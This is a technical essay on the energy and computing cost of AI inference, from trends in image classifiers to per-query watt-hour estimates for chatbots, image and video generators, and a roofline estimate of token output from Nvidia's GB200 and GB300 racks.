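Better hardware did less to limit the energy use of the largest language models because they grew so quickly. ELMo came out in early 2018, around the same time as the V100, and would have used about 1.5 thousandths of a joule per token on that chip. GPT-3, released a little over two years later, used about 1,300 times as much per token on an A100. The trend for smaller language models is closer to that of the median image network, and the study suggests that their energy use may even fall.

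Desislavov and colleagues conclude that energy per inference grows exponentially for the best models at any given time, but that models in general use can keep improving at almost constant energy. Their section on forecasts is more careful about the second claim, saying only that it is "less clear" whether efficiency gains offset growth for regular models. The caution is justified, because they count every network in the dataset as being in "general use", whether or not companies deployed it.

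The conclusion also holds only if people use the models as much as before. The study calls the number of inferences the "multiplicative factor" and compares AI with cars, which have become more efficient over two decades while their number on the roads has grown.

### One inference per person per second

Desislavov and colleagues considered the number of inferences per person too difficult to estimate, so they assumed that each person makes one AI-based decision, with one forward pass, every second, day and night. They then compared the energy this would use with two rates at which people already use energy.

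The first is the human body. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day is 8.4 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or 97 joules per second, which the study rounds to 100. The second is all the energy a person uses outside the body, including electricity, transport and heating. The study uses the 2019 figure for the United States, 79,897 kilowatt-hours per person per year, which is about 9,100 joules per second, and rounds it to 10,000.

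EfficientNet-L2, at 8 joules, would use a twelfth of the energy the body does and less than a thousandth of an American's total. ViT-G/14, at 40 joules, would also use less than the body. At 2 joules per token, GPT-3 would use about 250 joules per second, two and a half times the body's rate, if it produced 128 tokens per second. The study takes that speed as the most that a person talking to a language model would need. This is a generous limit, because 128 tokens are about 90 words, more than anyone reads in a second.

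The comparison shows how much one person's use would add to that person's energy budget. A power grid has to supply everyone at once. With 8.1 billion people,

8 joules per second × 8.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰ watts = 65 GW.

That is the output of about 65 large nuclear reactors running continuously, or 570 terawatt-hours a year, though the service seems negligible to each person who uses it. The total depends heavily on the network. It would be under 3 GW with the median network, which uses 0.33 joules per image, and about 280 GW with EfficientNet-L2, which Nvidia's measurements suggest uses 35 joules per image.

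The figure of one inference per second was a guess, and the study gives reasons why it could be too low. A self-driving car or a surveillance camera may run many forward passes per second, and software can feed text to a language model far faster than a person can. A camera that put 30 frames per second through EfficientNet-L2 would use 240 watts by the study's estimate, whether or not anyone was watching. The per-person framing works for AI that people consult directly, but not when machines generate most of the requests, as AI agents increasingly do.

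### Whether operations predict energy

The calculation assumes that energy use can be estimated from FLOP. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) had already questioned this in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*. They ran trained image networks 50,000 times each on a single picture and measured the electricity used. Across architectures, FLOP explained only 8% of the variation in energy (R² = 0.083) and almost none of the variation in running time. Within the VGG family, FLOP explained 99.9% of the variation in energy.

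Two networks can differ this much because some operations are harder to run than others. Henderson and colleagues cite MobileNet, a network designed to need few operations, as one example. Its depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, made up 3% of the multiply-adds but took 83% of the training time. They do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

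Desislavov and colleagues knew of this result and replied that it should not affect their estimates much, because they study trends over many years on a logarithmic scale, where scatter matters less. This is a good answer if the errors are random, since a network that uses twice the estimated energy then balances one that uses half, and the slope of the line stays the same. But errors that drift in one direction over time would change the slope, and there is some sign that they do drift. In Nvidia's measurements on the V100, EfficientNet-B4 from 2019 took about 3.6 times as long per operation as ResNet-50 from 2015. EfficientNets save operations by relying heavily on depthwise convolutions. If newer networks in general use are more like EfficientNet than ResNet, the study overstates how much energy they save, and the nearly flat line should slope upwards.

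A direct test needs measurements of many networks on the same hardware. Yang and Armour (2025), in *The Hidden Joules*, measured 1,200 ImageNet classifiers, the largest such comparison up to then. Their preprint, *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024), describes the set-up and supplies the figures below. They ran every network on two Nvidia chips, the A100 and its successor, the H100, using both PyTorch, the standard research framework, and TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for speeding up trained networks. For each network they started with one image at a time and doubled the batch until the chip's memory was full. Each measurement lasted at least ten seconds, and the chip's own sensor logged its power 100 times a second. They used random numbers in place of pictures so that loading files would not slow the chip.

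Energy per image varied about 10,000-fold between networks, and accuracy gains shrank quickly as energy increased. The first tenfold increase raised accuracy from about 40% to 80%, the second to about 87% and the third to about 90%. The last added almost nothing. The curve fitted to the most efficient networks would reach 100% accuracy at 207 megawatt-hours per image. This figure illustrates how steeply energy rises with accuracy and is not a forecast.

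This agrees with the 2021 finding that record accuracy takes exponentially more energy. The evidence on lower-energy networks supports the 2021 study less well. Yang and Armour sorted the networks by year of publication and found that new designs kept raising the highest accuracy and, less steadily, lowering the energy of the least accurate networks. Progress towards high accuracy at low energy was slower. All the networks ran on the same chips, so this comparison leaves out hardware progress, which the 2021 study counts. It therefore doesn't refute near-constant energy, but it does suggest that better chips did more than better designs to keep energy nearly constant.

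FLOP predicted energy far better here than in the 2020 test by Henderson and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.29. The correlation for the number of parameters was 0.66. The volume of activations, the intermediate results that a network passes from layer to layer, was a slightly better predictor than FLOP, at 0.90, probably because moving them through memory also takes time and energy.

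The batch size probably explains much of the disagreement. A small network that processes one picture at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, while a large one keeps more of it busy, so testing with single pictures understates the efficiency of small networks. Yang and Armour compared each network at its most efficient batch size. That is a fair way to rank networks, but it gives the best-case energy use, and a service that must answer each request immediately may not be able to wait for a full batch.

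Even with a high correlation across a 10,000-fold range, estimates for individual networks can be far off. The preprint estimated energy as the 2021 study did, dividing FLOP by the chip's speed and multiplying by its rated power. Measured energy was on average about three times the estimate, and in the worst case nearly 40 times. At their best batch size the networks used nearly the rated power, so the error must come almost entirely from running time. They ran at about a third of the assumed speed.

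How far this counts against the 2021 figures depends on what speed the preprint assumed, which it doesn't state. The A100 it tested has a rated power of 250 watts. If the preprint used the tensor-core peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the assumed efficiency would be about 1,250 GFLOP per joule. Correcting for the threefold error would reduce that to about 400, still well above the 131 that Desislavov and colleagues used, so their energy estimates would be too high. If it used the ordinary 32-bit peak of 19.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the assumed efficiency would be 78 and the corrected figure about 25, so their estimates would be about five times too low. Part of the error may also come from how the preprint counted FLOP. It used ptflops and torchinfo, two programs that report multiply-adds, and if it did not double their output, the average error shrinks from about 3.1 to 1.6.

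Software matters about as much as this average error. Running the same networks on an A100 with TensorRT instead of PyTorch cut energy by a factor of 3.9. With chip efficiency improving at 38% a year, the same saving would take about four years. An estimate based only on FLOP and a data sheet can't capture the effect of software.

In later tests, how closely FLOP tracked energy depended on the kind of model. For convolutional networks, *CARB* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between the two, although number precision alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.37. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a FLOP-based formula for image generators also worked for other architectures and a second type of GPU. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) tested language models on two programming tasks and found that FLOP correlated with energy when the models looked for security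 flaws, but not when they judged whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The second task involves more padding (filler tokens that bring all inputs to the same length), which a FLOP count includes even though it contributes nothing to the answer.

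## One chat prompt and one generated image

A chat answer takes hundreds of forward passes, and a generated image can take a hundred passes through a network with billions of weights. Energy per request is therefore usually given in watt-hours (1 Wh = 3,600 joules).

For an ordinary chat answer, recent figures are mostly close to 0.3 Wh. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled requests to large commercial models and got a median of 0.297 Wh but a mean of 0.797 Wh, because a few long requests use most of the energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured public models on Nvidia's B200 chips and found that answering a hard science question with reasoning took on average 25 times as much energy as a conversational reply. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher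 figure, 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* had to assume almost every input. The estimate, from early 2025, is for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. Epoch AI thought that it had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. To be on the safe side, it took the upper end, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter of them are active for each token. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words, then takes

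2 × 100 × 10⁹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The assumed chip is Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and the assumed utilisation is 10%:

10¹⁴ ÷ (0.10 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 seconds of chip time.

The user waits longer than that, because the chip works on many answers at once. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but with its share of the server and the data centre's overhead it can account for about 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumes that it draws 70% of this on average, so the answer uses

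1.01 s × 1,500 W × 0.70 ≈ 1,060 joules ≈ 0.29 Wh.

The 10% utilisation figure is based partly on prices. Llama 3.1 405B is openly released, so its price should be close to cost. A million tokens take 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $0.22 on an H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at its 8-bit peak. The average price was $3.50. If providers make little profit, this implies a utilisation of about 6% of the 8-bit peak, or 13% of the 16-bit peak used in the energy estimate, so 10% is reasonable.

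Since the estimate is a chain of multiplications and divisions, each assumption can be varied separately:

| Assumption | Epoch AI's value | Alternatives | Resulting Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 25 to 200 billion | 0.07 to 0.59 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 261 to 2,000 | 0.15 to 1.18 |
| Utilisation | 10% | 30% to 5% | 0.10 to 0.59 |
| Share of full power drawn | 70% | 25% to 100% | 0.11 to 0.42 |

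The lower active parameter count assumes a 100-billion-parameter model with a quarter of its parameters active, and the higher one assumes a 200-billion-parameter model with all of them active. Responses in a dataset of chatbot conversations averaged 261 tokens. Power matters least, and its error partly offsets the error in utilisation because a chip that is idle most of the time also draws less power. Active parameters and utilisation could each change the result severalfold, but response length matters most in practice because it varies so much between requests. At 7,000 tokens, which is typical of reasoning on hard problems, the formula gives 4.1 Wh.

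Answer length also explains most of the difference from the older, widely quoted figure of 3 Wh, which Alex de Vries published in 2023. That estimate assumed 2,000 output tokens and 175 billion parameters, which together account for a factor of seven.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates energy per query without using FLOP or utilisation. It divides the power of a server with eight H100s by the number of tokens per second the server produces in Nvidia's benchmarks, which gives the energy per token. For public models with more than 200 billion parameters and a median answer of 300 tokens, the estimate is 0.31 Wh per query, with half of the simulated queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For a median answer of 5,000 tokens, it is 3.91 Wh.

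### What a long input adds

The 0.3 Wh figure leaves out the energy for reading the prompt, which is negligible for a typed question but not for an uploaded document. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 10,000 input tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, uses around 2.4 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens uses around 40 Wh.

By the 2N rule, reading 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much as writing the answer. The energy rises only eightfold because prefill uses the chips more efficiently. The extra 2.1 Wh corresponds to about 7.2 seconds of H100 time at 1,050 watts, which implies a utilisation of at least 28%.

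Increasing the input from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens takes about nineteen times as much energy, because attention work grows with the square of the length. If we fit a linear and a quadratic term to the two estimates, attention accounts for about a tenth of the reading energy at 10,000 tokens and about half at 100,000. Epoch AI suggests that a million tokens would take about 100 times as much energy as 100,000. The fit gives a factor nearer 57, since the linear part is still large at 100,000 tokens. Both figures assume ordinary attention, and Google has probably found a more efficient method for its models with very long inputs. In a longer conversation, the KV cache lets the model avoid processing the document again for every message.

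### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

Google can measure what outsiders have to assume. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, identified all the models behind the Gemini Apps chatbot, including those that route and rank prompts. They recorded the power of the machines running these models and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For May 2025 they report 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt:

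| Part | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips in active machines | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |

The total excludes training, data storage, the user's device and the network outside the data centre. It also leaves out the network inside the data centre as negligible. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that the total doesn't cover requests for images or video.

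An energy estimate can depend as much on what a study counts as on how it measures. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the active AI chips in the most efficient data centres. Across the whole fleet, total energy is 1.7 times that of the AI chips alone, which gives a rough way to scale up studies that measure only GPUs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a June 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how OpenAI arrived at that figure. All these figures are close, which supports the order of magnitude but doesn't confirm Epoch AI's individual assumptions, because a smaller model at lower utilisation could use the same energy.

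### Why a median hides heavy use

Google's figure is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the median of individually measured prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts up the ranking until they reached half of the total. They reported the average for the model at that point. Long prompts to that model raise the figure, but the energy used by models higher in the ranking does not affect it.

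Suppose 90% of prompts go to a model that averages 0.24 Wh and 10% to a larger one that averages 4 Wh. The median by this method is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.62 Wh. If the larger model's energy doubled, the median would stay the same. A company's total energy use is the mean times the number of prompts, so it can't be calculated from the median.

The method also affects comparisons over time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies it was about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. But if a small model's share of prompts rises from just under half to just over half, the median drops to that model's average, even though total energy hardly changes.

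Garland and Heneghan estimated how uneven the energy use might be. They simulated six kinds of request on four model designs based on large public models:

| Request | Median Wh | Mean Wh | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 | 1.70 |
| Answer using retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 | 2.75 |
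| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 | 5.30 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 | 20.45 |

The top 10% of requests used 58% of the energy. That share depends on an assumed mix of tasks, but the model's speed estimates have some support. Predicted throughput was within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 13 benchmark cases not used to calibrate the model.

Oviedo and colleagues found a similar concentration. In their model, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and making a tenth of them long raises this to 1.7 GWh. The long queries then use about 63% of the total. The two results are not independent, because Garland and Heneghan took their assumptions about server power and overhead from Oviedo and colleagues.

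Chung and colleagues measured an average of 717 tokens and 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for conversational replies, and 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) for reasoning answers. These energy figures cover only the GPUs, running at their most efficient settings. Multiplying them by Google's ratio of 1.7 gives about 0.09 and 2.2 Wh.

Longer answers account for a factor of ten of the difference, and the rest comes mainly from higher energy per token. Qwen 3 32B, a public model that can answer with or without reasoning, used 0.151 joules per token in conversation and 0.312 on hard problems. Longer answers have larger KV caches, so the chip's memory could hold only 128 answers at a time instead of 512, and the energy used to fetch the weights was spread over fewer answers.

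Agents use still more energy, because one instruction can start many model calls. An agent that made 20 calls would use 32 Wh if each call used the table's mean for a reasoning request. Garland and Heneghan estimate that multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of prompts people type underestimates the total for a university today by a factor of 3.4. In their scenario of heavy agent use in 2030, it would underestimate the total by a factor of about 15.

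### From energy back to FLOP

Converting Google's energy figure into FLOP requires the number of operations per joule, which varies even for one model on one chip. By the 2N rule, Qwen 3 32B performs 64 GFLOP per token, so the measurements above correspond to about 424 GFLOP per joule in conversation and 205 on hard problems. At these rates, the 0.14 Wh (504 joules) used by Google's AI chips would correspond to 1 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is at the lower end of this range.

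The true figure could be well below it. The Qwen measurements come from fully loaded chips, and Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. A service that has to answer quickly may run smaller batches. Google also uses its own chips, whose efficiency on these models is not public.

Energy use alone isn't enough to determine model size or answer length. A total of 10¹⁴ FLOP could come from generating 500 tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters, or 5,000 tokens with one that has 10 billion.

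### A picture as input

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the text during prefill. The picture therefore adds energy use in both the encoder and the language model, which then has more input to process.

*Modality Inflation* (Moghadampanah, Rezaei Shahmirzadi et al., 2025) measured the energy used for image encoding and prefill on an A100, for four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and images of 512 by 512 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder used 20.8 joules, about six times as much as LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder used only 9.5 joules, but it produced so many visual tokens that prefill processed about 3,700 tokens and used another 96 joules. InternVL3 used only 8 joules for prefill.

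By the 2N rule, LLaVA-OneVision's prefill takes about 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 3,715 = 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. The chip finished the prefill in 0.278 seconds, running at 60% of its peak 16-bit throughput.

Each additional picture added about 15 to 35 joules, or 0.004 to 0.01 Wh. Desislavov and colleagues estimated that EfficientNet-L2 uses 8 joules to label a picture on the same type of chip, so even a small vision-language model can use more energy per picture than a record-setting classifier from 2020. In a model the size assumed for GPT-4o, 1,000 visual tokens would add roughly 0.2 Wh at Epoch AI's rate for long inputs.

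The effect of image resolution on energy use depends on the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to a fixed size, so its energy use hardly changes, while Qwen2.5-VL's rises steeply above 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Preparing images can also slow the system. In tests by Chung and colleagues, the host processor sometimes couldn't cut up images fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Energy per token with image input was 1.1 to 5.2 times that with text alone, and with video it was 1.3 to 15 times.

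### A generated picture

Most image generators whose energy researchers have measured are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. Every step is a forward pass over the whole picture, in compressed form, so

total FLOP = text encoding + steps × one denoising pass + decoding to pixels.

Classifier-free guidance, a common setting, doubles the denoising compute by running each step both with and without the prompt. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* calculates that denoising takes over 90% of the FLOP even with only 10 steps.

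A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 4,096 patches. If a network applies 10 billion weights to each patch, one pass takes about 8.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, excluding attention. With guidance, each step requires two passes, so 50 steps take 8.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 80 times Epoch AI's estimate for the chat answer.

The difference in energy is smaller because the chip processes all the patches together and memory access rarely slows it down. Qwen-Image, a public model with 20 billion parameters, used 3.58 Wh on an A100 to generate a picture of this size with 50 steps and guidance. That is about 12 times Epoch AI's figure for a chat answer. At 256 by 256 pixels, with 10 steps and no guidance, it used 0.051 Wh. (The source's values in joules per image are actually totals for 100 images.) The measurements cover only the GPU's energy above its idle level.

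The larger setting has 16 times as many pixels, five times as many steps and twice as many passes per step, so FLOP should rise at least 160-fold, but energy rose only 70-fold. Small images use the chip less efficiently, and fixed overheads make up a larger share of their energy.

Parameter counts poorly predict the energy used per image. Chung and colleagues found that this energy varied 20-fold between image models at their default settings. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 denoising steps instead of 28.

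### A generated video

Generating each video took 26,000 to 1.16 million joules (7 to 322 Wh) in the same tests, counting only the GPUs. A video model has to denoise many frames, and it usually denoises them together so that objects move consistently. Attention compares each patch with patches from every frame, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches.

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked this out for WAN2.1-1.3B, a public model with 1.3 billion parameters. It compresses four frames into one and covers 16 by 16 pixels with each token. For 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels, just over five seconds of video, their formula gives

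(1 + 81/4) × (720/16) × (1,280/16) = 76,500 tokens.

With the paper's dimensions for the network, one denoising pass takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, of which comparisons between video tokens make up 84%. The 2N rule would give only about a ninth of the total. Fifty steps with guidance come to 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 45.6% of an H100's peak, the utilisation that Delavande and colleagues fitted to their measurements, this takes

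1.8 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (0.456 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 406 seconds,

and at 700 watts the GPU uses 79 Wh. They measured 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh. The host processor and memory brought the total to about 90 Wh, some 300 times Epoch AI's estimate for a chat answer.

Doubling the number of frames at this size would multiply the compute by about 3.5, while doubling the steps would double it. AnimateDiff, the lightest model tested, used far less energy, partly because its frames were smaller and it took fewer steps. It used 0.14 Wh for 16 frames in four steps. The 14-billion-parameter version of WAN2.1 used 415 Wh at the same settings as the smaller version.

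The public code for WAN2.1 left out some ways to save energy. Its developers report that reusing intermediate results between steps makes the model up to 1.62 times faster, and that lower numerical precision makes it about 1.27 times faster. If both gains applied in full and energy use fell in proportion to running time, the five-second clip would take about 44 Wh instead of 90 Wh.

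## How many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce

Another way to estimate inference compute is to calculate how many requests the chips could serve in total. This requires a figure for utilisation, which has no standard value for inference. In May 2026 Epoch AI avoided this problem by calculating how long a given machine takes for each stage of an answer, then correcting the result with benchmark data.

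The calculation needs a model whose design is public, so Epoch AI chose Kimi K2.6, by the Chinese developer Moonshot. It was then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. It has about a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token. The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the company's newest at the end of 2025 (a successor, Vera Rubin, has since appeared). Epoch AI assumes that they all sit in racks of 72. There were about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, or 3.5 million chips. Together they had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing speed.

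The estimate covers requests with 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 input tokens, each with 1,000 output tokens. The shortest is a common benchmark size and a little longer than the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Agentic coding requests average about 25,000 input tokens, and long coding sessions can go well beyond 128,000. Every user must get at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed of Moonshot's own service. The estimate assumes that all the chips serve this one model around the clock, so it gives the maximum possible output rather than actual use.

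### The longer of two times

Epoch AI takes the time for each stage, prefill or decode, as

time = max(computing time, data-moving time).

Engineers call this a roofline model. It works because one of the two times is often much longer than the other, and because a chip can do both jobs at once, for example by fetching the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer. If the two times were equal and did not overlap, the true time would be twice the estimate.

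A GB200 rack has a peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers and half that for 8-bit numbers, and it can read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit arithmetic for the weights and 8-bit arithmetic for attention. For a request with 8,000 input tokens, the weights take 2 × 32 × 10⁹ = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so prefill takes

8,000 × 6.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 0.71 milliseconds

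for each user. Attention adds about 0.22 milliseconds, given the model's 61 layers with 64 attention heads each and an average of 4,000 earlier tokens to attend to. The rack also has to read all the weights, because different tokens use different parts of the model. At half a byte each they take up 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.87 milliseconds to read. It reads them once for all users together, so with more than one user, arithmetic is clearly the limit.

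In decode, the rack must read the weights again for every output token. A thousand readings take 868 milliseconds, however many users share them. The rack must also read each user's KV cache at every step. Kimi K2.6 compresses this cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, so at an average length of 8,500 tokens, each user's cache takes up about 0.3 gigabytes. Reading one user's cache a thousand times takes 0.52 milliseconds, but working directly on the compressed cache takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic.

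Some of the intermediate figures in Epoch AI's article disagree with each other. The table compares them with a recalculation from the model's dimensions, in milliseconds for a batch of B users:

| Stage | Work | Epoch AI | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | Arithmetic | 1B | 0.93B |
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | Moving data | 0.9 + 0.0005B | 0.87 + 0.0005B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | Arithmetic | 0.3B, later 0.5B | 0.29B |
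| Decode, 1,000 tokens | Moving data | 868 + 0.5B | 868 + 0.52B |

The only discrepancy that matters is in the arithmetic time for decode. The article gives 0.3B as the time for each decoding step, although it is the time for all 1,000 tokens, and then uses 0.5B when it adds up the stages. With either figure, moving data takes longer than arithmetic in decode for any number of users.

### Serving many users at once

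A rack's output depends heavily on how many users' requests it runs together, known as batching. With 100 users, decode takes 868 + 52 = 920 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, decode takes 1,320 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 660,000 tokens per second. Total output rises sixfold, while each user's speed falls by only 30%, from about 1,090 to 760 tokens per second.

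The trade-off is harsher on real systems. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 per second, or 32 per user, and the slowest tenth of users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. A figure for tokens per second therefore means little without the number of users sharing the machine.

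Chunked prefill makes use of the arithmetic units while decode leaves them idle. The system splits the next users' prompts into pieces and processes one piece alongside each decoding step. A batch then takes as long as the larger of two totals, the arithmetic for both stages or the data movement for both. With Epoch AI's rounded figures this is

max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

The two are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises the rack's total output until that point, after which arithmetic is the limit and more users only make everyone's answer slower. The recalculated figures for both stages move the crossover to about 1,200 users. Longer inputs bring it down to far fewer users, because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the input length while cache reading grows only in proportion to it. For 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI's figure is 130 users, and the recalculation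 gives about 250.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack has to read the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. Epoch AI assumes that good implementations triple the speed of decode. The formula then has a third as many passes, so the time spent moving data falls from 868 + 0.52B to about 289 + 0.17B milliseconds. The amount of arithmetic rises a little because the large model also checks guesses that it then rejects.

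The effect of each method is easiest to see for a fixed batch of 870 users, with the recalculated figures and no allowance for rejected guesses:

| Method | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, then decode | 2.13 s | 410,000 |
| Chunked prefill | 1.32 s | 660,000 |
| Speculative decoding | 1.25 s | 700,000 |
| Both | 1.06 s | 820,000 |

Speculative decoding alone gives a gain of 1.7 times, in line with the 1.6 to 2 that Epoch AI gives for its overall effect. Combining the two methods gives less than the product of their separate gains, because arithmetic becomes the limit. With both methods, the crossover falls to under 300 users, so a rack can reach its maximum output with fewer users, each of whom gets faster answers.

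Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives about 610,000 tokens per second for the rack (the article gives 640,000 elsewhere). This estimate is below 820,000 partly because chunked prefill can't combine the attention work, which runs separately for each user.

### Calibration on benchmark runs

These figures assume perfect hardware and software. To correct them, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes its predecessor as running continuous tests across hundreds of chips, whereas older benchmarks gave results for a single point in time. InferenceX records the chips, batch size, text lengths and number format of each run, so a modeller can predict the result of the same run and compare it with the measured one.

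Epoch AI predicted the wait for the first token and the time per token after that for 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share its core architecture with K2.6. It then adjusted three parameters to minimize the typical error. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per decoding step. The bandwidth figure is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also includes the effect of time chips spend sending data to each other, which Epoch AI's calculation doesn't represent separately.

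The fixed delay adds five seconds over 1,000 steps, which is large compared with the ideal time of 1.3 seconds for the whole batch of 870 users with chunked prefill. But the delay is the same for any number of users, so operators can spread it over larger batches. At 35 tokens per second, a user waits almost 29 seconds for 1,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of time to process larger batches.

After calibration, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. The 27,000 racks together then produce 10.8 billion. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, so 21,000 of them would add up to 12.6 billion if output rose in proportion. The sum is about 23 billion, close to Epoch AI's rounded result:

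| Input and output tokens | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

For each person on Earth, this is between roughly 160,000 and 6.5 million tokens a month.

The figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation from the 111 benchmark runs used for calibration, since even the highest-output runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. This makes the totals less certain. Before the correction, the model overestimated output in these runs fivefold on average, but the correction for a full rack is only a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI attributes the difference to smaller errors in high-output runs. If the error for full racks were closer to the average, the total for short requests would be about 7 billion.

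Better software would raise the total. According to Nvidia figures reported by The Decoder, the company increased the output of its GB300 racks on one MLPerf test by a factor of 2.7 in six months without changing the hardware, so efficiencies fitted to runs from early 2026 may already be out of date.

### Why long inputs cut output fortyfold

The result for 128,000 input tokens is a fortieth of the result for 8,000, although the answers are equally long. Most of the difference comes from reading the input. These are the times per user on a GB200 rack at peak speed, in milliseconds:

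| Work | 8,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, weights | 0.71 | 11.4 | 16-fold |
| Prefill, attention | 0.22 | 57 | 256-fold |
| Decode, arithmetic | 0.29 | 3.1 | 11-fold |
| Decode, reading the KV cache | 0.52 | 7.8 | 15-fold |

Sixteen times as many tokens pass through the weights, and each attends to sixteen times as many earlier tokens. Total arithmetic therefore rises 58-fold, and the share spent on attention during prefill grows from less than a fifth to about 80%. The gap in Epoch AI's results is smaller, partly because reading the cache, which grows less than arithmetic does, also slows short requests, and partly because both results are rounded to one digit.

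Counting only output tokens also makes the gap look larger. When the racks produce 20 billion output tokens per second, they process 180 billion tokens per second including input. With long requests, they produce 500 million output tokens per second but process about 65 billion tokens in total, so the total falls less than threefold. A supply estimate in output tokens therefore can't be compared with a company's total token count unless that count separates input from output.

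The 48,000 racks have a combined 4-bit peak of 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. By the 2N rule, 180 billion tokens per second for short requests take 1.15 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is 27% utilisation, and 65 billion for long requests take only 10% of the peak. Dividing peak speed by 2N and assuming full utilisation would give about 73 billion output tokens per second for short requests, nearly four times Epoch AI's result, and ten times its result for long ones. In the long case, the chips spend most of the remaining time on attention, which 2N leaves out.

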